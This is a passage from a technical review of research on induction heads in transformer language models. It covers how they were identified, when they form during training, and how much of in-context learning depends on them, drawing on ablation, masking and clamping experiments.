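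Zeroing a head usually has the drawback of giving later layers unusual inputs. This matters less in attention-only models with fixed attention patterns, where, apart from rescaling, zeroing a head only subtracts its contributions from the logits. But fixing the patterns also preserves a previous-token head's effect on where the induction head attends, even when the previous-token head is zeroed. The method therefore measures how much the induction heads' copying matters but largely hides the contribution of the previous-token heads.

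A second measure used the same ablations to check whether induction heads caused the particular mix of gains and losses in the phase change. Let ℓ_start and ℓ_end be lists of the losses on 10,000 tokens at the beginning and end of the window. The direction of the change is

v = (ℓ_end − ℓ_start) / ‖ℓ_end − ℓ_start‖.

If removing a head changes the losses by Δ, the product Δ · v is negative when the removal tends to undo the phase change. Suppose there were only two tokens, "leys" and "Potter", whose losses changed by −3 and +1 during the phase change. If removing a head then changed those losses by +2 and −0.5, the product would be about −2.1. Olsson and colleagues found negative values for induction heads, so removing these heads tended to bring back the old errors and reduce the new ones.

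Two heads were exceptions. The six-layer attention-only model developed a head late in training that was not an induction head, yet removing it also had an effect like reversing the phase change. The six-layer model with feed-forward blocks had one induction head whose removal changed the in-context learning score in the opposite direction from the others. The researchers couldn't explain either head.

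Ablations are harder to interpret in models with feed-forward blocks. Removing a head might push a block's inputs out of their normal range and cause damage unrelated to the head's usual role. Ablation can also hide a head's importance when a block normally uses two heads but needs only one, because removing either seems harmless. Training can hide a head's importance in a similar way. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) compares changes in the induction scores of heads in two openly available Pythia language models. The heads mostly changed in the same direction in the model with 14 million parameters, while in the model with 160 million, some strengthened and others weakened.

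Artificial tasks allow a more direct test. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a model whose loss dropped suddenly as induction circuits formed, and whose accuracy reached 99.99%. The researchers then cut the direct route from the first-layer heads to the output but left the second-layer heads' attention patterns and values intact. Accuracy fell only to 99.98%. Earlier in training, the first-layer heads had contributed to the predictions directly, so the model had switched from one method to another.

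### How far the evidence reaches

Olsson and colleagues did no ablations on their large models because of the cost. Larger models have more heads to remove, and each test takes longer. By their estimate the cost grows with the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so a model a thousand times larger would cost about 10,000 times as much to test. They graded their evidence separately for small and large models. These are their grades for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning:

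| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward blocks | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Smeared keys | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablations | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | None |
| Strongest overall | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

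"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the evidence for the weaker claim, that induction heads account for some in-context learning, as strong and causal in all the small models. It rates the evidence in the large models as medium, based partly on the finding that heads that copy random tokens also seemed to take part in translation and pattern matching.

The correlation in large models is also less precise than it sounds. The researchers saved these models only when the number of training steps had doubled. For the models with up to 16 layers, the nearest snapshots are at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one falls within the window of 2.5 to 5 billion. Two changes a billion tokens apart could therefore look simultaneous. The small models were saved every 50 steps, so they provide much better evidence that the changes coincide.

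Something else in the training might have caused both changes. In the small models, the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, rose until 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the window. But the one-layer models had the same schedule and no bump, so the schedule alone can't have caused the bump. Models that shared a dataset were also trained on the same texts in the same order, which may help explain why their bumps came at similar times. The phase change still occurred when the researchers trained small models on books alone. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) examines what determines when the phase change occurs.

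The alternative that Olsson and colleagues find most compelling is that the phase change may be when models learn composition in general, where a head builds on the output of a head in an earlier layer. Induction heads would then form alongside many other composed heads. Those others might account for more of the improvement in a large model, because it has more heads to combine.

The smeared-key experiment counts against this idea in small models. With only one layer, no head can use another's output, yet the model still improved once its heads could copy by induction. Muşat and colleagues found something similar in a small artificial model whose training they described with 19 numbers. Three of these grew large, and together they made up an induction head. When they allowed only those three to change, the head still emerged, slightly faster than before. But a model with one head per layer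 has little room for other composed heads, so neither experiment rules out the idea in a model with 1,600 heads, like the largest that Olsson and colleagues studied.

Olsson and colleagues also discuss earlier experiments by O'Connor and Andreas on which features of a text help a model predict what comes next. Word order mattered, as it should if models look up what followed a token earlier in the text. However, removing every word except the nouns sometimes lowered the loss, which is hard to reconcile with a circuit that depends on adjacent tokens. Olsson and colleagues give this result little weight because the differences were small and appeared only when O'Connor and Andreas retrained the model on the altered text.

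### The same score at every size

After the phase change, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens was about 0.4 nats in nearly every model with more than one layer, from a two-layer model to the one with 13 billion parameters. It barely changed with further training. Olsson and colleagues had expected in-context learning to improve gradually and to be greater in larger models. They also measured from other positions to the end of an 8,192-token text, but the differences between models remained small.

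Larger models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, which the score leaves out. In an invented example, a small model's loss falls from 3.4 nats at the 50th token to 3.0 at the 500th, and a large model's falls from 2.4 to 2.0. The large model is far better at both positions, but the two have the same score.

The researchers call this "strange" and don't claim to have explained it. A large model starts from a lower loss, so further improvements should be harder, and it isn't clear why its greater ability should offset this so exactly. They raise the possibility that the information a model gets from the earlier text overlaps little with what it can learn in other ways. Copying fits this idea fairly well, since a model can't use general knowledge to predict an invented name before the text mentions it. Results from Arora and colleagues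 also weakly support the idea, though they compare two models, which are too few to establish a trend. Their transformer with 360 million parameters beat the one with 125 million by only 0.08 nats on repeated pairs but by 0.16 on other tokens.

The mechanism behind the score can change even while the score stays constant. The loss at the 50th token keeps falling during training, so the loss at the 500th must fall by the same amount to keep the gap at 0.4 nats, and new mechanisms might be responsible for that. Olsson and colleagues therefore think the case for induction heads is stronger at the phase change than at the end of training. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) addresses the separate question of how much the score measures besides copying by suppressing copying during training.

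Attributing the predictor's goal to these models would lead us to expect later tokens to become easier to predict with training, but it would give us no reason to expect that smearing the keys would let a one-layer model catch up. The circuit does predict this. It also explains the new error at "Mrs Potter", which a good predictor might have avoided because the previous sentence mentions "the Potters". The speaker's goal predicts none of these results, and neither the circuit nor either goal predicts when in training the bump will occur.

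## When in training the copying circuit forms

The circuit implies that a standard one-layer model will never have a bump, but it doesn't predict when a deeper model will have one. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider note that earlier studies found induction heads forming after anywhere from 64 million to 3 billion training tokens. To narrow this range, a forecaster needs to know how the model is trained and what its training text is like.

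In each training update, the model reads a batch of texts, and the training process then adjusts all the weights once. The batch size is the number of texts in a batch, and the context length is the number of tokens in each text. With a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024, a model reads 16,384 tokens per update.

### A formula for the starting point

Aoyama and colleagues trained small models on a billion tokens of web text and saved 30 snapshots of each. Most of the models had two layers and 50 million parameters, and the largest had 24 layers and 350 million. Batch sizes ranged from 4 to 512 and context lengths from 4 to 2,048. For each model, they tracked the highest prefix-matching score of any head. This score stays low at first, then climbs steeply and levels off, so they fitted three connected straight lines to it and took the first bend as the start of the climb.

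Models with context lengths of 16 or less formed no induction heads. The researchers added six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, which gave them 35 starting points, and fitted

U = e^13.26 × B^−0.37 × C^−0.62,

where U is the number of updates before the heads start to form, B is the batch size and C is the context length. Multiplying by B × C turns updates into training tokens:

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38.

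With a larger batch, induction heads form after fewer updates but more tokens. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by 23% and raises the number of tokens by 55%. Doubling the context length cuts updates by 35% and raises tokens by 30%.

For a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024, the formula with less rounded exponents gives

ln U = 13.263 − 0.369 × ln 16 − 0.6155 × ln 1,024 ≈ 7.97,

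so the heads should start to form after about 2,900 updates, or 48 million tokens. Three training runs with these settings averaged about 3,200 updates, or 53 million tokens. The snapshots were 10 million tokens apart at this stage, so the forecast was about as good as the measurements allow.

The researchers ran five other combinations three times each. They report the averages as logarithms, apparently to base 10. Converting these and applying the formula gives the following comparison:

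| Batch size | Context length | Forecast updates | Observed updates | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 16,000 | 20,300 | −21% |
| 16 | 256 | 6,800 | 6,700 | +1% |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,900 | 3,200 | −10% |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,900 | 2,900 | −34% |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,350 | 970 | +39% |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 810 | −1% |

These errors are small next to the range of dates in earlier studies, but the comparison isn't an independent test, because the data used to fit the formula included one run of each combination. Aoyama and colleagues also fitted the formula to 28 of the 35 models and tested it on the other seven, rotating until they had tested every model. On the held-out models, it accounted for between 77% and 93% of the variation in starting points. They also report a correlation of 0.986 between forecast and observed numbers of tokens, but this overstates the formula's accuracy, because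 both numbers are updates multiplied by the same batch size and context length.

Model size had no detectable effect on when the circuit started to form, but the 95% confidence interval still allows a model with 100 times as many parameters to start nearly twice as early or as late. All the models that the researchers trained themselves had the same peak learning rate, so the formula can't show how changing the learning rate affects the timing.

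The formula is least reliable when each update already covers a lot of text. Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 should have cut the number of updates by 40%, but it cut them by only 16%. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that extra text eventually does little to improve each update. They also suspect that long contexts make the search harder because more tokens compete for the head's attention, which could eventually delay the heads' formation.

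In the artificial lookup task of Muşat and colleagues, the training time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length quadruples the time. A longer list in that task adds wrong items to search through, but the model still answers only one question per list. In ordinary text, a longer context also gives the model more repetitions to learn from.

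### Repetition has to be reliable

Training favors copying only if it improves predictions. Aoyama and colleagues measure this with frequency and reliability. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the text. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In *lamp seven crust Ohio violin under maple forty lamp seven crust*, 3 of the 11 words are repeats, so the frequency is 0.27. Two of the three repeats are followed by the same word as before, and the last has no next word yet, so the reliability is 0.67.

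The researchers generated artificial texts of 64 tokens from the word-pair statistics of web text. In the second half of each text they imposed one of ten frequencies and one of six reliabilities, and they trained a model on each of the 60 combinations. Induction heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not at a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, although the texts contained just as many repeated pairs. This makes sense because at a reliability of 0.1, a head that copies the earlier continuation is wrong nine times out of ten.

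They fitted a curve to the 60 results. It puts the best prefix-matching score at one half when

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378.

The required reliability is 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1 and 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01, so even very reliable repetition may not produce strong heads if it is rare. The fitted scores were typically off by about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This curve doesn't carry over directly to real text. By the researchers' counts, web text in 64-token pieces has a frequency of about 0.17 and a reliability of about 0.07. The curve would require a reliability of 0.30, yet models trained on web text with that context length formed induction heads. One likely reason is that repetition in real text is uneven. Names and technical terms may recur far more reliably than the average token, whereas every token in the artificial texts had the same rates.

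Other features of language matter too, at least in borderline cases. The researchers designed nine artificial languages and trained models on them at several frequencies and reliabilities. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, only one language produced induction heads. Its word frequencies were as uneven as those of natural language, and its words fell into categories whose members had similar continuations.

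### Why the loss drops suddenly

None of this explains why the heads form abruptly after a period of little progress. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues investigated this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* using two-layer attention-only models. Each training sequence showed two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then showed one of the characters again, and the model had to give that character's label. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the model couldn't memorize them.

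The models soon learned to choose between the two labels in the text, which made them right half the time. They then stalled until induction heads formed and the loss suddenly dropped. Aoyama and colleagues describe a similar sequence in work by Edelman and colleagues (2024), who trained models on strings of two to eight symbols with changing rules about which symbol follows which. Those models first treated all symbols as equally likely, then favored the ones that were common in the string, and finally based their predictions on what had followed the current symbol earlier. During a plateau, then, a model may be relying on a simpler strategy that works some of the time.

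The simpler strategy explains where the loss stalls but not why the improvement is then so fast. For that, Singh and colleagues use a toy model in which the output is a product of three parts. They use vectors, but single numbers show the same effect. Let a, b and c measure how well each part works, and let training reduce the loss

L = ½(1 − abc)².

Training then changes a at the rate

da/dt = bc(1 − abc).

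If all three numbers start at 0.1, the rate is about 0.01. If b and c are already 1, the rate is 0.9, about 90 times as fast. Each part improves slowly while the others are poor, and as they all improve, they speed each other up.

To find out whether an induction circuit has parts like this, the researchers clamped some of its operations, meaning that they fixed them in their finished form from the start of training and let the model learn the rest. They did this in a model with only one active head in the second layer:

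| Fixed from the start | Left to learn | What the loss did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole first layer | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
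| First layer and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth decline |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the sudden drop probably happens because the model learns three operations together: the previous-token head's operation, the induction head's matching, and the induction head's copying. The three numbers that grew large in Muşat and colleagues' model correspond closely to these operations. Earlier researchers had mostly treated copying as easy and concentrated on matching.

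Knowing the circuit's operations also helps predict delays in its formation. Matching took longer to learn when the researchers increased the number of different characters, and copying took longer when they increased the number of possible labels. Each change slowed only one of the two operations, but both delayed the full model's drop in loss. The researchers suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models for the same reason, though they didn't test this.

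The number of active heads also affected the timing. With only one of the eight second-layer heads active, the model still learned the task almost perfectly, but later. The other heads therefore seem to speed up learning, even though the finished model hardly needs them.

Clamping gives stronger evidence than watching scores rise together, because it changes the course of training. But it supplies a perfect component from the first step, which never happens in ordinary training. A task with two labeled images is also much simpler than predicting text.

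### Changing how much repeated pairs count

If repeated pairs cause induction heads to form, making those pairs count for more or less in training should change when the heads form. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tested this in a two-layer attention-only model with 3 million parameters, the same one in which *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* tracked the order of the heads. They first needed to know which training tokens mattered to the induction circuit. For each token t and each of the model's 16 heads h, they estimated

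χ = −Cov(φ_h, ℓ_t − L),

where ℓ_t is the loss on the token and L is the average loss. The covariance is taken over many small random variations of the trained weights, and φ_h is the rise in average loss when only head h varies.

This gave 16 numbers per token. The researchers then looked for the combinations of these numbers that varied most from token to token. The second most variable combination was strongly negative for tokens that completed a repeated pair. In a scientific abstract, for example, it was strongly negative for rare biological terms, but only from their second appearance onward.

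They then trained four new models at each of four settings, which gave tokens with values below −2 a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4 in the loss. Tokens with values above 0 kept a weight of 1, and the weight changed gradually in between. At the highest setting, a token with a value of −1 therefore had a weight of 2.5.

With a weight of 0, hardly any induction heads formed. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier than usual and reached higher prefix-matching scores. The unweighted models typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. Training stopped after about 20,000 steps, well after the heads usually form, so the experiment can't show whether a weight of 0 prevents them permanently or delays them for a very long time.

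The intervention was also less precise than changing only the repeated pairs, because a weight of 0 also changed how the heads responded to word endings, numbers and opening brackets. The combination of numbers reflects the balance between the induction circuit and the rest of the model. None of the four settings ignored an equal number of unrelated tokens, which would have been a useful control. The researchers needed a finished model to choose the weights, so this is more a way of controlling the circuit than of forecasting it from scratch.

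Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of real text passages with repeated pairs. This significantly affected how steeply the prefix-matching score rose, but not when the rise began. Their result does not necessarily contradict the earlier formation, because a steeper rise reaches any given score sooner even if it begins at the same time. Their test also included few models, and the rise tended to begin earlier with more repetition, so they could have missed a real effect on when it began.

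### Exact copying comes much later

*Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2024) appears to put the circuit's formation at a very different point in training. The researchers trained 12-layer, 162-million-parameter models on 40 billion tokens. Training loss leveled off after 5 billion tokens, but copying was poor until 10 billion and improved suddenly at 15 billion. The researchers compare this to grokking, in which a model suddenly succeeds on new examples long after it has fitted its training examples.

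They showed the model 50 random sequences in a row, averaging 18 tokens each, then repeated the first 12 tokens of one. The model had to produce the remaining six tokens exactly. If a model gets each token right with probability q, independently of the others, it passes with probability q^6. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the pass rate from 2% to 53%, so a gradual improvement in copying single tokens can look sudden. The model also had to find the right place among about 900 tokens, which is hard when weak matching spreads its attention over too many of them.

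By Olsson and colleagues' measure, the same models learned to use context much earlier. Their in-context learning score settled at about −0.5 nats after roughly 1.85 billion tokens. For the main batch size of 512 texts and a context length of 1,024, Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts that the heads start forming after about 0.4 billion tokens. This estimate is rough because the models and learning rates differ, but it fits the early change in the score. The dates are compatible because one marks the start of the circuit's formation, another the end of its measurable growth in usefulness on ordinary text, and the third reliable copying of long random strings.

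Aoyama and colleagues saw a smaller gap of this kind in their own models. They fitted a separate formula to how often a model's top prediction correctly continued a repeated random sequence. At a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024, the fitted improvement starts at about 9,200 updates, three times as late as the rise in the prefix-matching score. In one model trained with a batch size of 512, the correct token moved sharply up the ranking of possible next tokens but didn't reach the top, so the model seemed to fail the test completely.

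The formula also predicts that larger batches reduce the number of updates needed, but Lv and colleagues found that exact copying developed after about 38,000 updates whether they halved or doubled the batch. They trained on eight processors at once, so their three batch sizes ranged from 256 to 1,024 texts per update. The formula already overstates the effect of batch size in that range, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks.

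Lv and colleagues also found that the sudden improvement came earlier with a higher learning rate or with dropout, which randomly switches off some of the attention during training. Dropout moved the improvement from 15 billion tokens to 10 billion. Predicting when a model will copy long strings accurately would therefore require taking these settings into account. A flat training loss or a stable in-context learning score would not show that the ability had finished developing.

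If we assume a model has the predictor's goal, we correctly forecast that it won't copy when repetition is unreliable, because copying would make its predictions worse. But we would also expect it to copy rare pairs that are reliable, and the models often failed to learn this. The circuit helps explain the plateau and the sudden drop, but the estimates of when they occur come from formulas fitted to earlier training runs. Assuming the model has the speaker's goal doesn't let us forecast any of these results.

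## Training a model with the copying signal removed

The strongest interpretation of the phase change is that it marks the arrival of in-context learning in general, so a model that forms induction heads also gains the basis for translating from examples or answering questions in a demonstrated format. Observing ordinary training can't test this, because one model learns all these abilities from the same text. Researchers have to suppress copying during training and see whether the other abilities still develop. Wang and Murfet had prevented induction heads from forming by reweighting tokens, but they were studying how to control the circuit and used a model with only 3 million parameters. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* describes a related intervention in models large enough to learn some tasks from examples.

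### Which tokens stop counting

The researchers call their method HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The model reads ordinary text, but its training loss leaves out every token that completes a pair already seen in the same text. If x_j is the token at position j, the masked positions are

M = { j : (x_{j−1}, x_j) = (x_{i−1}, x_i) for some i with 1 < i < j }.

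The loss is the average of −ln p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) over all the other positions.

In the sentence *the cat saw the dog and the cat ran*, with each word as one token, the pair "the cat" appears twice, so the second "cat" doesn't count. The second and third "the" do count, because each follows a different word. "Dog" also counts, because "the dog" is new.

HAPAX penalizes copying as well as removing its benefit. At the second "the", an induction head would promote "cat" at the expense of the correct token, "dog", and this error counts toward the loss. At the third "the", the same head would be right, but its correct prediction doesn't count. In any text, a token counts toward the loss only if it has never followed the preceding token before, so copying an earlier continuation can only make the loss worse.

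The rule also masks repeated tokens that have little to do with copying. Once a text contains "of the", every later "the" after "of" is masked, although a model could predict it from grammar alone. This helps explain why the rule masked 31.7% of tokens in the Pile, while Arora and colleagues, who excluded frequent pairs, found repeated pairs at only 6.4% of positions.

The main experiment compared two models with a billion parameters each, one trained with the normal loss and one with HAPAX. Both were trained on 41.7 billion tokens over 19,900 steps, using the settings of the Pythia models. A third model served as a control for the first 5,000 steps. It had as many masked tokens in each text as the HAPAX model, but at random positions.

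### Much less copying, but not none

To measure copying, the researchers showed each model 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 again, and checked whether its top prediction was the 25th. These are the results at step 5,000, along with the loss on ordinary text with every token counted:

| Model | Correct on repeated random tokens | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random masking | 93.5% | 2.70 |
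| HAPAX | 13.3% | 3.76 |

Masking nearly a third of the tokens at random did almost no harm, so the fall in copying must come from which tokens were masked.

HAPAX's loss is 1.09 nats higher than the normal model's, a gap too large to come only from failing to copy. If the whole gap lies in the masked 31.7% of tokens, the loss on those tokens averages about 3.4 nats higher, so HAPAX typically gives them about a thirtieth of the probability that the normal model does. It seems to have learned to avoid pairs it has already seen. Its accuracy at repeating passages of real text also rose early in training, because it got better at predicting text in general, but then fell.

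In the normal model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point in training. Only one did in the HAPAX model, and scores in that model rose gradually instead of jumping. The heads that still attended to the right token often failed to copy it. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the HAPAX model, six lowered the probability of the token they should have copied, compared with two of the top ten in the normal model.

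By the end of training, HAPAX's accuracy on random tokens was 66% below the normal model's, which suggests that it had regained some ability to copy since step 5,000. One reason may be that previous-token heads are useful for other things, such as joining the pieces of a split word. To test the effect of these heads, the researchers took the output of an early layer with a previous-token head from the partly trained normal model and inserted it into an untrained one. The highest prefix-matching score in the later, still random layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Some heads thus have a slight tendency to match before any training, which appears once another head provides information about previous tokens.

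The researchers had first tried to prevent copying by targeting the heads directly. They added the prefix-matching score to the loss so that training would lower it. The score fell, but the model still copied. At the end of *lamp seven crust Ohio violin … lamp seven crust*, it would attend to "violin" instead of "Ohio", one position too late. That position can still supply the answer, because a previous-token head may have stored "Ohio" there. They also tried resetting heads in a smaller model to random weights whenever their scores passed 0.3, but the model ended up with about three times as many induction heads as usual. A model with a low prefix-matching score may still be able to copy, and training tends to produce some form of copying as long as copying helps predict the text.

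### Tasks with new answers

The next part of the experiment used tasks that the prompt teaches by example. In an extractive task, such as picking the first word in a list, the answer appears in the prompt. An abstractive task requires an answer that the prompt doesn't contain. For example, after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model has to produce "Cairo".

HAPAX did badly on extractive tasks, as expected. When the task was to choose the first of three words, the normal model was right 95% of the time and HAPAX 19%, worse than chance. If in-context learning in general depended on copying, performance on abstractive tasks should have dropped as well.

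The researchers tested 34 abstractive tasks with five examples each. Some had so few possible answers that the right one often appeared among the examples anyway. They therefore ran every task a second time, using only examples whose answers differed from the correct one. The average accuracies, in percent, were:

| Tasks | Normal | HAPAX | Normal, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
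| Spelling and capitals (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Facts and sequences (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

HAPAX was about as accurate as the normal model in the standard test and more accurate when the examples in the prompt never contained the answer. Part of the normal model's standard score evidently came from repeating answers in the prompt. On the task of naming the instrument a musician plays, which has only four possible answers, the normal model's accuracy fell from 24% to zero when the answer was missing from the examples.

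However, the seven-point lead in the second test makes HAPAX look better than it is. Answers in these prompts come after the same punctuation each time, and HAPAX learned in training that whatever followed a token before is unlikely to follow it again. That is always true in this test, because the correct answer is excluded from the examples. In a sentiment task with two labels, all five examples would carry the wrong label, so a model can do well just by not repeating them. HAPAX rose from 17% to 37% on sentiment, while the normal model fell from 65% to 3%.

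The fairest comparison is on word forms, meanings and translation, where excluding the answer hardly changed any score. HAPAX did better on both groups. For example, it formed past tenses correctly 78% of the time, against 55% for the normal model. The normal model may have lost some of these points because its induction heads made the answers to earlier examples more likely. HAPAX had learned to do what the examples demonstrated, with far less copying than usual. Both models also did better with five examples than with one on most tasks, so their scores didn't depend only on what they had learned in training.

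The timing of the models' improvement also counts against the strongest reading. In two additional training runs, both kinds of model scored below 3% on abstractive tasks whose examples excluded the answer until about step 3,000, then improved together, so losing most of its copying didn't delay the HAPAX model.

A stricter version of the method did worse. It also masked pairs that only resembled an earlier pair, such as the same word with and without a leading space, which removed 52.5% of tokens from the loss. Copying fell 89% below normal, and accuracy on the standard abstractive tasks fell to 10.9%. With the answer excluded, accuracy was 12.8%, still below the normal model's 15.1%, although translation improved. The researchers attribute the damage to the loss of other useful training signals. That is plausible, but without a control that masked 52.5% of tokens at random, their results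 don't rule out that the remaining copying mattered.

The main comparison uses only one random seed, since the two additional runs used different hardware and numerical precision. At 2.8 billion parameters, HAPAX scored higher on the standard test, with 25.2% against 23.0%. But these models are small by current standards, and many of their scores are very low. For example, HAPAX translated only 2% of Polish words correctly. The random-masking control stopped at step 5,000, which is too early to show much about abstractive tasks. There is good evidence that some abstractive learning can develop without the usual phase change, but the evidence is much weaker for harder tasks and larger models.

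### What the in-context learning score was measuring

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* reverses the sign of the in-context learning score, taking the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, so a positive score means the model predicts the later token better. If HAPAX models can learn from examples, their scores should be positive. In the additional runs, the normal model reached 0.45 nats at step 1,600, after about 3.4 billion tokens, and settled at 0.42. This closely matches the phase change that Olsson and colleagues observed. The HAPAX models' scores stayed near zero until about step 1,800 and then went negative, meaning the models predicted the 500th token worse than the 50th.

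HAPAX showed no in-context learning by this measure, although it learned tasks from examples about as well as the normal model. The score averages over ordinary text, where nearly a third of tokens complete a repeated pair. These pairs are more common at the 500th token than at the 50th, so copying improves the score, and a model that has learned to avoid repetition makes worse predictions later in the text.

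The researchers recomputed the score using only texts in which neither the 50th nor the 500th token completed a repeated pair. The normal model's sudden jump disappeared, and both models improved gradually, with no statistically significant difference between them. The jump in the original score therefore came mostly from better copying. That score peaked at step 1,600 in the normal model, well before accuracy on abstractive tasks began to climb, which stayed below 3% until about step 3,000.

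Yin and Steinhardt also reversed the sign of the measure, and they recommend calling it "token-loss difference" so that nobody confuses it with success on tasks. Olsson and colleagues had already noticed that damaging most other heads raised their score, which would be odd if the score measured ability. Olsson and colleagues' ablations in small models are still sound evidence about the loss on later tokens, but they provide little evidence about tasks taught by example.

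### Inferring a task in stages

HAPAX leaves open what kind of circuit a model uses when copying can't solve the task. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Beyond Induction Heads*, using a model with two attention layers and a small final classifier. Each prompt showed four items with their labels and then a fifth item to label, which never appeared among the examples. Each of three tasks assigned labels to items differently. The model had to infer the task from the examples, then recall the label that task gives to the fifth item.

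Accuracy rose in three jumps, to about 35%, 75% and 100%. At first the model used only the fifth item, and with three tasks it could guess right about a third of the time. Next it attended to the labels in the examples but ignored which items they belonged to. In the last stage, the first layer joined each item to its label and the second layer attended to the joined pairs.

Labels alone help because they rule out some answers. Suppose there are only two tasks, every item has a different label within each task, and the fifth item could be labeled A or B. If A already belongs to one of the four examples, the answer must be B. With K items in all, the misleading label appears among the examples with probability p = 4/(K − 1). A model that otherwise guesses is then right with probability

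p + (1 − p)/2,

which is 0.75 when K is 9. The measured accuracies closely followed the researchers' theoretical predictions.

The last stage reuses part of the induction circuit: the first layer acts as a previous-token head, joining an item to the label that follows it. But the second layer can't just copy a label, because the correct one may not be in the prompt. This may be why models can learn abstractive tasks without strong induction heads while still depending on parts of the same circuit. When Minegishi and colleagues gave the model several heads per layer, different heads specialized in parallel and accuracy improved more smoothly. A smooth accuracy curve in a large model could therefore hide several abrupt changes.

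### Adding practice at copying

The opposite intervention is to add copying examples to the training data. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed ordinary training text with short passages made of 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again. At the start of training, such a passage came before half of the ordinary texts, and this share fell steadily to zero. They trained models with 130 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters, using the same amount of computation as for models trained only on natural text.

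Training with added copying strengthened induction heads but brought no consistent benefit on tasks taught by example. On 14 standard benchmarks, the best billion-parameter model with added copying averaged 24.3%, compared with 24.2% for the one trained only on natural text. These averages are so low that the benchmarks may have been too hard to reveal a benefit. On 19 simpler tasks, such as changing capital letters or choosing a word from a list, the billion-parameter model trained only on natural text did best.

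Sabry and Belz then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. The models trained only on natural text had the largest relative drop, so they depended more on their strongest induction heads even though they had less induction activity overall. Sabry and Belz suggest that extra training on copying spreads it over more heads, which makes each one easier to replace. A high prefix-matching score is therefore a poor guide to how much a model depends on a head.

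Some of the models were trained on reversed copies instead, in which A B C was followed by C B A. Almost no heads that copy backward formed. One likely reason is that the induction circuit can't simply run in reverse, because attention reads only backward, so a position can't store which token comes after it.

### Removing heads from finished models

HAPAX and the copying practice show what a model can learn under altered training, but not which heads an ordinary model uses after training. Experiments on trained models seem to give conflicting results about that.

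In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022), Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues examined OPT-66B, a model with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 attention heads. Removing each head separately would have taken too much computation, so they estimated each head's importance from how sensitive the loss on the correct answer was to that head's output. They then removed heads in steps of 10%, starting with the least important. Average accuracy on 14 tasks barely changed until about 70% of the heads were gone.

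A small number of heads in OPT-66B scored well on both matching and copying, and they partly overlapped with the heads that mattered for the tasks. This overlap doesn't show that the tasks depended on copying, because a head can do more than one thing. Mostly the same heads were important whether the prompt had five examples or none, so many of them may help with answering questions in general. Bansal and colleagues concluded that induction heads weren't the only heads with such abilities.

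Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed the induction heads themselves from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. In one task, the model had to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they alternated, like X H X H, and "Bar" if they were random. Guessing would be right half the time. With ten examples, the accuracies in percent were:

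| Heads removed | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3 | 88.1 |
| Top 1% by prefix matching | 59.7 | 73.4 |
| Random 1% | 85.9 | 86.9 |
| Top 3% by prefix matching | 51.5 | 72.5 |
| Random 3% | 79.7 | 84.1 |

The effect is striking because one percent of the heads in Llama-3-8B is only about ten. The researchers chose the random heads from the same layers as the induction heads, so the layer can't explain the difference. On several ordinary language tasks, removing induction heads also removed much of the benefit of having examples, and on Llama-3-8B's sentiment task it removed all of the benefit.

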